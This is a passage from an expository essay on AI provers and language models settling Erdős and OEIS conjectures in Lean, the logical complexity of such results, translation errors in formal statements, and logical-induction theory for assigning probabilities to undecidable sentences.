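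They ran the system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in an open library of Lean conjectures, and it settled nine. The 353 included variants and separate parts of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine to seven problems and consider four of those seven unambiguously resolved. In another of the seven, the word "density" had several possible meanings. The system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under a second, and the conjecture is still open under a third.

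### 492 conjectures about number sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists number sequences and conjectures about many of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 of its open conjectures and had a language model select 500 that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proving. An AI system then translated these into Lean. After eight were removed for technical reasons, their prover settled 44 of the remaining 492.

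In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same conjectures to general language models with simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100, with a limit of $200 each. The share settled rose about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before, so the success rates don't apply to famous problems.

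Adamczewski lists the most expensive conjectures that either of the two Claude models settled. The models proved 34 of the first 50 and disproved the other 16. Most of the disproofs give a counterexample to a Π1 sentence. For example, one conjecture was that 2 · 100,943 · 3^m − 1 is never prime for m ≥ 1. It fails at m = 39,101, where the number is a prime with 18,662 digits.

Another conjecture was that a number n above 2 is prime if and only if it divides the numerator minus the denominator of H(n − 2), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, as in Lagarias's inequality. The counterexample is 283,686,649, the square of the prime 16,843. The model found it using an unusual divisibility property of 16,843, though checking each n in turn would also have reached it.

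Most of the 34 proofs label a Π1 sentence "true", which search can never do. Some label sentences at higher levels of the hierarchy. One shows that the nth root of the nth term of a certain sequence approaches a limit. This is a Π3 sentence because it means that for every margin there is a point after which all values stay within that margin of each other.

One of the disproofs has no counterexample. The conjecture was that, in a certain sequence, half the terms are even in the long run and infinitely many neighboring terms differ by 1. The model proved that these two claims can't both be true, so the conjecture is false, but the proof doesn't label either claim separately.

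### Correct labels for mistranslated sentences

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal sentence, but not whether that sentence expresses what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski used the 492 translations without checking them again, and readers soon found errors. In the mailing-list discussion started by Adamczewski's *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), one reader points to a conjecture that a certain sequence is defined for every positive n. The Lean version also included n = 0, and a model disproved it using that case. The label "false" is correct for the Lean sentence but does not show whether the original conjecture is true.

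Mistranslation can also lead to a "true" label when the original conjecture has not been proved. Neil Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, conjectured that one sequence matches a second sequence, taken from a published figure, apart from a shift. The translation defined the second sequence in terms of the first, so the proof was immediate.

Adamczewski recommends treating any conjecture settled for less than $5 with skepticism, since mistranslated sentences tend to be easy to settle. The 50 most expensive conjectures cost at least $12 each, so their split between proofs and disproofs is more informative than one that includes the cheap ones, though expensive conjectures can also be mistranslated.

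The library that supplied the 353 Erdős statements uses this effect to find errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the library, which contains 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove them, and when people inspect the successes, they mostly find translation errors. Trying both directions matters because a missing condition can make a true conjecture false, while an unintended extra condition can make a hard conjecture easy to prove. The project has corrected 291 mistranslations so far.

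### AlphaProof's training

Trying to both prove and disprove statements can also produce training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for Lean proofs step by step. Together with a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formalized statements, which it tried to prove or disprove (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, November 2025).

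Translation errors do less harm in training than in a benchmark, because a mistranslated statement still has a truth value and a Lean proof can label it correctly. The system can learn from the statement even if it is an odd exercise.

Proofs and disproofs label some universal sentences true and others false. This removes the simplest shortcut in data from search, where every labeled universal sentence is false. A statement that AlphaProof neither proves nor disproves has no label, but a later, stronger version of AlphaProof may settle it, so the labeled part of the 80 million statements can grow during training.

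### Marks in the Erdős problem database

Bloom's database marks an open problem "falsifiable" if a finite counterexample could disprove it, "verifiable" if a finite example could prove it, and "decidable" if only a finite check remains.

The three marks correspond roughly to Π1, Σ1 and Δ0. Four of the conjectures that Bloom chose for the benchmark illustrate the levels:

| Conjecture | Level | What search could do |
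| --- | --- | --- |
| For every n > 2, 4/n is a sum of three different fractions 1/x, 1/y and 1/z | Π1 | refute it |
| Some finite list of remainder conditions, with different odd divisors above 1, covers every integer | Σ1 | confirm it |
| Only finitely many powers of 2 have just the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 | Σ2 | neither |
| For every n ≥ 4, there are n points with whole-number distances, no three on a line and no four on a circle | Π2 | neither |

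In the first row, the sizes of x, y and z have a bound that depends on n, so a program can check each n. In the second row, a program only has to check the integers up to a common multiple of the divisors, because the pattern repeats after that.

The marks and levels don't match exactly. A level belongs to one sentence as written, but a database entry may contain several questions. Many entries are about real numbers or infinite sets, so they have no level until someone restates them in arithmetic. One example is the question of whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The corners can have any real coordinates, but for each number of corners a program can decide whether a counterexample exists, so the claim can be restated as a Π1 sentence.

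A finite object can also settle some sentences at higher levels. For example, a new loop would disprove the Collatz conjecture. Whether a sentence counts as "decidable" also depends on what mathematicians have already proved, as it did for the ternary Goldbach conjecture.

### Are AI results limited to Σ1?

In 2024 Dean and Naibo argued that results obtained with AI methods come from brute-force search, which can decide only statements of low logical complexity. All three of their examples, including the cap-set bound, were Σ1, and they expected the pattern to hold for "current and foreseeable results".

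One of the best-known results of 2026 is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps given by polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said that it had been found with Claude Fable 5. To check an explicit counterexample with rational coefficients, one calculates the determinant and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place. "There is such a map" is therefore Σ1, and the map is a witness. *Formal Conjectures* reports that a Lean proof confirmed the result, using a statement already in the library.

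The disproof of the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 has a different form. Erdős conjectured that, for every ε > 0, any sufficiently large set of n points in the plane has at most n^(1+ε) pairs at distance exactly 1. For given n and rational ε, a program can decide whether some arrangement exceeds this bound. The conjecture is therefore a Π3 sentence, of the form "for every ε there is an N such that the bound holds for every n above N". No single arrangement refutes it, because N can be chosen larger than the number of points in that arrangement. A disproof has to show that, for some ε, there are exceptions beyond every N, which is a Σ3 sentence. For a fixed ε, the claim that there are exceptions beyond every N is still Π2.

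GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős benchmark are also hard to reconcile with a limit at Σ1. Four of the five have a direct form in arithmetic:

| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra proved | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| #1 | For every ε > 0, some set of n positive whole numbers, none above ε · 2^n, has a different sum for each of its subsets | Π2 |
| #126 | For sets of n numbers, the smallest possible count of primes dividing sums of two different members grows faster than log n | Π3 |
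| #548 | Every graph with n ≥ k vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices | Π1 |
| #571 | For every rational α from 1 up to but not including 2, some bipartite graph has an edge limit that grows like n^α | Π3 |

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups with edges only between the groups. The "edge limit" in problem #571 is the largest number of edges that a graph with n vertices can have without containing the chosen bipartite graph.

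Problem #1 dates from 1931. Erdős conjectured that if all subsets of a set of n positive integers have different sums, the largest number in the set is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The numbers 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(n−1) have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. A single set can rule out some fractions but not all of them, so it can't refute the conjecture. Tom Bohman had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that sets exist for which it is as small as one likes, but the proof doesn't construct them or show how large n has to be.

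For problem #126, GPT-6 Astra proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times the square root of n. With the constant fixed, this stronger sentence is Π1, while the original question is Π3. This is another case where proving a stronger sentence at a lower level labeled the original.

The proof for problem #548 is short. The vertices of a graph with n vertices and m edges can be listed in n! orders. Adding up the number of neighbors of the first vertex over all these orders gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge contributes 2(n − 1)!. If the graph contains no copy of some tree with k vertices, induction shows that this total is at most (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

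The fifth result, the disproof of problem #74, concerns infinite graphs, so the original conjecture is not a sentence of arithmetic. In a graph coloring, joined vertices must have different colors. According to the conjecture, for every function f that grows without limit, however slowly, there is a graph that needs infinitely many colors even though any n of its vertices form a graph that becomes bipartite after removing at most f(n) edges. The counterexample is a function f for which every such graph needs at most three colors. For a particular computable f, proving this for all finite graphs is enough, and that claim is Π1. Calculation alone therefore can't confirm this counterexample, although it can confirm the one to the Jacobian conjecture.

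One might still defend the limit because any claim of provability is itself Σ1. The claim that problem #571 is provable from Lean's axioms means that a finite formal proof of it exists, and GPT-6 Astra found one. In this sense, every system that produces formal proofs finds witnesses for Σ1 sentences.

This defense is correct about provability, but it applies equally to every theorem that people have formally proved, so the limit is no longer specific to AI. It also shifts the Σ1 classification to a different sentence, since "Problem #571 is provable" is Σ1 but problem #571 itself is Π3. The proof labels both sentences "true", so Σ1 is not the limit for conjectures that AI systems can settle.

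In a broad sense, the method is still brute force, because a model generates candidate proofs and Lean tests them. But it does not search exhaustively. No computer could go through all possible texts up to the length of even a short Lean proof, yet GPT-6 Astra settled problem #548 in one of three attempts, for $363. The five solved problems do not contradict Dean and Naibo's broader argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult, because that argument rests on theorems about all sentences.

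## Predictions for sentences that never receive a label

Suppose a truth predictor's labels come from a program that lists the theorems of PA, and the predictor gives the independent sentence Con(PA) a probability of 99%. A second predictor gives Con(PA) 1% and matches the first on every other sentence. Both fit every label that will ever appear equally well, so neither training nor testing can favor one over the other.

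If the predictor still gives the negation of Con(PA) 1% after the change, the two probabilities no longer add up to 100%. But many sets of probabilities both match the labels and are consistent with each other. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some structures satisfy all of PA's axioms and make Con(PA) false. One predictor could give probability 1 to exactly the sentences that hold in the standard model, and another to exactly those that hold in one of these other structures. Both match every label from PA, as does any weighted average of them, so Con(PA) can have any probability.

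No program computes either of these two predictors. But programs can produce the same disagreement, and the theory of logical induction shows how.

### Probabilities as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them daily as it receives new theorems. By day n, it might have received every PA theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The probabilities serve as prices for shares in the sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. At a probability of 40%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents.

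A trader is a program that decides on each day n what to buy and sell, within a running time limited by a fixed power of n. Because we may not yet know which sentences are true, we value its holdings under every way of marking all sentences "true" or "false" that agrees with the theorems proved so far and with the meaning of "not", "and" and "or". A trader exploits the market if, across all these markings and all days, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk 50 cents a day until the sentence was proved, and gain 50 cents a day from then on.

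A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader exploits. Theorem 3.6.1 states that, for any program that lists theorems, another program can compute a logical inductor. Roughly, this second program merges more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the merged trader has no reason to trade. To ensure that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy a sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. If the sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, this trader would have a reason to trade at every price.

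### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence converges (Theorem 4.1.1). If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, while never risking more than 40 cents. The limits also obey the laws of probability (Theorem 4.1.2). Theorems have limit 1, refutable sentences have limit 0, and if PA proves that A implies B, then B's limit is at least as high as A's.

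A program much simpler than a logical inductor could get the theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence 0 until it finds a proof, but logical inductors are faster. By Theorem 4.2.1, if a program can write down a sequence of theorems quickly, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each single input, with a proof that traces the program's run to the end. For large enough n, the market prices the claim about input n close to $1 by day n, possibly long before that run could finish.

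The general claim, "the program never outputs anything except 0, 1 or 2", is then a true Π1 sentence that PA doesn't prove, and its price never approaches $1. By Theorem 4.6.2, a sentence's price has a limit below $1 if the theory doesn't prove the sentence, and above $0 if the theory doesn't refute it. To see why, suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence sank towards $0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, some marking always makes every share worth $1, so the trader's possible gain is unlimited. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price of an unproved sentence can't approach $1.

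By Theorem 4.6.4, the limiting probability of an independent sentence is at least C/2^k away from both 0 and 1, where C is a positive constant and k is roughly the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the sentence. This bound is the same for true and false sentences, and it rules out only values very close to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the limit for Con(PA) need not be especially high.

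Prices are much more accurate for claims with a bound. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction in PA" on day n tends to $1 (Theorem 4.9.2). Theorem 4.10.3 gives a similar result for programs that run forever, so if Antihydra never halts, the price of "Antihydra halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to $0. But if PA cannot prove that Antihydra never halts, the price of the unbounded claim "Antihydra halts" stays above some positive amount forever.

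As with provisional labels, nobody can tell in general when a price has come close to its limit. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence, a day after which the price stays within 20 cents of its limit. It could then separate all theorems of PA from all refutable sentences by checking whether each sentence's price on that day is above 50 cents, but logicians have proved that no program can do this. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

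### Two programs that agree on every label

We can also use the market to build the pair of programs promised above. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B gives a conditional price for A, given B. By Theorem 4.7.2, conditioning all the prices of a logical inductor for PA on a sentence consistent with PA gives a logical inductor for PA with that sentence as an extra axiom. If PA is consistent, this works for both Con(PA) and its negation. Let M+ be the market conditioned on Con(PA) and M− the market conditioned on the negation.

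In both markets, M+ and M−, the price of every theorem of PA tends to $1 and the price of every refutable sentence tends to $0. Both also price easily listed theorems correctly before they are proved. But the price of Con(PA) tends to $1 in M+ and to $0 in M−.

No computation refutes M−, which in the limit gives probability 1 to the existence of a contradiction in PA but does not predict that any particular search for one will succeed. Theorem 4.9.3 extends the result about bounded proofs to any consistent theory, so for every length f(n) that a program can compute in advance, M− also comes to assign probability close to 1 to "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols".

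### The price of certainty about Π1 sentences

A true Π1 sentence can pass every test without its probability approaching 100%. This may look like a defect, and a requirement Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 would rule it out. He proposed that a reasoner's probability for a true universal claim should tend to 100% as the reasoner sees more instances of it.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback of this requirement in 2013, described in the abstract given in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*. Suppose that a program computes probabilities that converge, that the limits satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and that every true Π1 sentence has limit 1. Then some short true Π2 sentences have limits arbitrarily close to 0. The coherence conditions have to be weak because, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable process can meet Gaifman's requirement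 and also have fully coherent limits.

One way to prove the theorem uses a relative of the sentence E that defeated provisional labels for Π2:

1. Construct a Π2 sentence E that is true exactly when, for every day, there is a later day on which the program gives E a probability below 1%.
2. Suppose E is false. Then there is a day N from which E's probability never falls below 1%.
3. "From day N on, E's probability never falls below 1%" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limit is 1.
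4. This Π1 sentence implies that E is false. By coherence, "not E" has limit 1 and E has limit 0.
5. But a probability that never falls below 1% can't tend to 0. So E is true, its probability falls below 1% again and again, and its limit is at most 1%.

The argument also works for any smaller positive percentage. It fails at step 3 for a logical inductor, because its probabilities for a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove have a limit below 1.

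Sawin and Demski's theorem is a reason not to reward a predictor for near-certainty about every universal claim that search has not refuted. "No pair of twin primes has more than a million digits" is such a claim, since PrimeGrid's pair is well below that size. A coherent predictor that is almost certain of it must also be almost certain that the twin prime conjecture is false. Finding a pair that large would refute the claim, but the same problem would then arise for "no pair has more than two million digits". A more careful reward might let confidence grow so slowly that only the true Π1 sentences reach certainty in the limit. The theorem shows that even this fails for some true Π2 sentences. It does not show that the twin prime conjecture is one of them, and nobody would otherwise ask about the sentence E used in the proof. But search can't expose these errors, because it never labels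 a Π2 sentence "true".

### The order in which theorems arrive

The textbook way to learn from theorems is to start with some probabilities and use Bayes's rule to condition them on each theorem as it arrives. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push a probability up and down at will without showing the learner anything false.

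The result (Theorem 3 there, proved mainly by Scott Garrabrant) holds when a program computes the initial probabilities, they respect "not", "and" and "or", and no theorem of PA has initial probability 0. Let S be a sentence whose probability is neither 0 nor 1.

1. Some theorem B of PA has a probability of at most 1/2 given S. If there were none, checking whether a sentence's probability given S exceeds 1/2 would separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.
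2. Since B is a theorem, so is "if S, then B". Show that to the Bayesian.
3. Conditioning on it removes the cases in which S is true and B is false, which carry at least half of S's probability. It removes no case in which S is false. The odds of S therefore fall by at least half.

Ten such theorems lower the probability of S from 50% to below 0.1%. Using "not S" in place of S raises it again. Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one cuts a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. The axiom of choice implies that this is possible, and someone who finds it absurd may come to doubt the axiom.

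If S is independent of PA, the swings in its probability can continue forever. If PA decides S, they stop when the reasoner sees the proof or refutation, but until then the person choosing the theorems can make the probability as wrong as they like. Demski worries less about a hostile teacher than about a reasoner who misleads itself by how it picks which proofs to look at next.

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the problem comes from ignoring how the observations were selected. If someone hands you only red balls from a pit, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether they were deliberately choosing red ones.

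Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that includes a model of the source. The modeled source draws sentences at random forever, and every sentence has some positive chance of coming up in a draw. It skips any sentence that contradicts the ones already kept by the rules for "not", "and" and "or". The initial probability of a sentence is the probability that the source keeps it at some point. When the seventh theorem arrives, the Bayesian conditions on its being the seventh sentence kept, not just on its being true.

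The trick with "if S, then B" now has only a limited effect. As long as the sentences so far do not settle S, the next draw might be S itself, so the probability of S is at least the chance of drawing it. For the same reason, it is at most 1 minus the chance of drawing "not S". If both chances are one in a thousand, no sequence of theorems can push the probability of S below 0.1% or above 99.9% without settling S. The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences eventually arrive, not on their order. If those sentences are exactly the theorems of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution over the ways to complete PA.

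Logical inductors do not follow Bayes's rule from day to day, but their prices converge for any computable listing of the theorems. In both systems, the probability of an independent sentence converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, so the limit for a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove is below 1.

### Guessing truth without a proof

Bengio and Whitammer compare guessing without a proof whether a statement is true to language modeling. Only a tiny fraction of character strings are sensible paragraphs, and a model trained on a sample of those paragraphs can estimate whether a new string is one. Provable statements are likewise a small fraction of the statements in a formal language, and a learner might pick up from known theorems what other provable statements look like. They expect a compact body of theorems to help with these guesses, just as a good scientific theory helps predict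 the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run.

The comparison replaces truth with provability. This may make little difference for most statements that mathematicians care about, but it changes the right answer for independent sentences. PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so a learner that predicts provability in PA should give both a probability near 0, while a learner that predicts truth must give them probabilities that add up to 1. Bengio and Whitammer note that incompleteness makes the provable statements a smaller part of the language, but they don't say what the learner should do with the rest.

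It also matters for their proposal to choose what to prove next, which suggests measuring how uncertain the learner is about a statement, since it would learn most from a proof or counterexample where it is least sure. An independent sentence with a prediction near 50% would keep scoring highly on this measure, because no proof or refutation would ever change the prediction. A learner that followed this rule alone could keep returning to sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms.

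### Whether anyone can check such guesses

Probabilities for sentences that never get a label can still be provably bad. Suppose a predictor gives Con(PA) 20% and its negation 30%. At those prices, ten shares in each cost $5 together and are worth $10 whichever is true. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as a profit even though none of the shares ever pays out. This is one reason a logical inductor's prices for independent sentences have to be consistent with one another.

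One could also build a record of a predictor's accuracy by writing down its probabilities for today's open conjectures and scoring them as proofs and counterexamples come in. Garrabrant and colleagues give a standard for such guesses. One example is a sequence of claims that certain digits of π, too far out to compute in time, are 7s. If no efficient method can predict these digits better than chance, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth claim on day n tends to 10% (Theorem 4.4.2).

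Even a guesser that assigns the right probabilities can have a poor record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where one unpredictable digit of π determines whether the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But each cluster, once complete, makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones keeps swinging between more than 90% and less than 10%.

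The case against trusting these predictions starts from M+ and M−. Both assign probabilities that are coherent in the limit and get every label from PA right, but they disagree completely about Con(PA). We cannot use a record of past labels, however long, to choose between them. A good record on conjectures that were settled later is evidence about other conjectures of the same kind, but it includes no sentences that stay unlabeled forever, and the share of truths among those sentences may be quite different.

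M+ and M− both come to predict that every bounded search for a contradiction in PA will fail, which gives some support to a view Demski mentions, that it doesn't much matter what we believe about undecidable sentences. But Con(PA) has a truth value, so at most one of the two markets is right about it. Anyone who accepts Gentzen's proof has a good reason to prefer M+, but choosing M+ for that reason amounts to adding a label by hand. Another pair of markets, built the same way on PA plus Con(PA), will then disagree about whether that theory is consistent.
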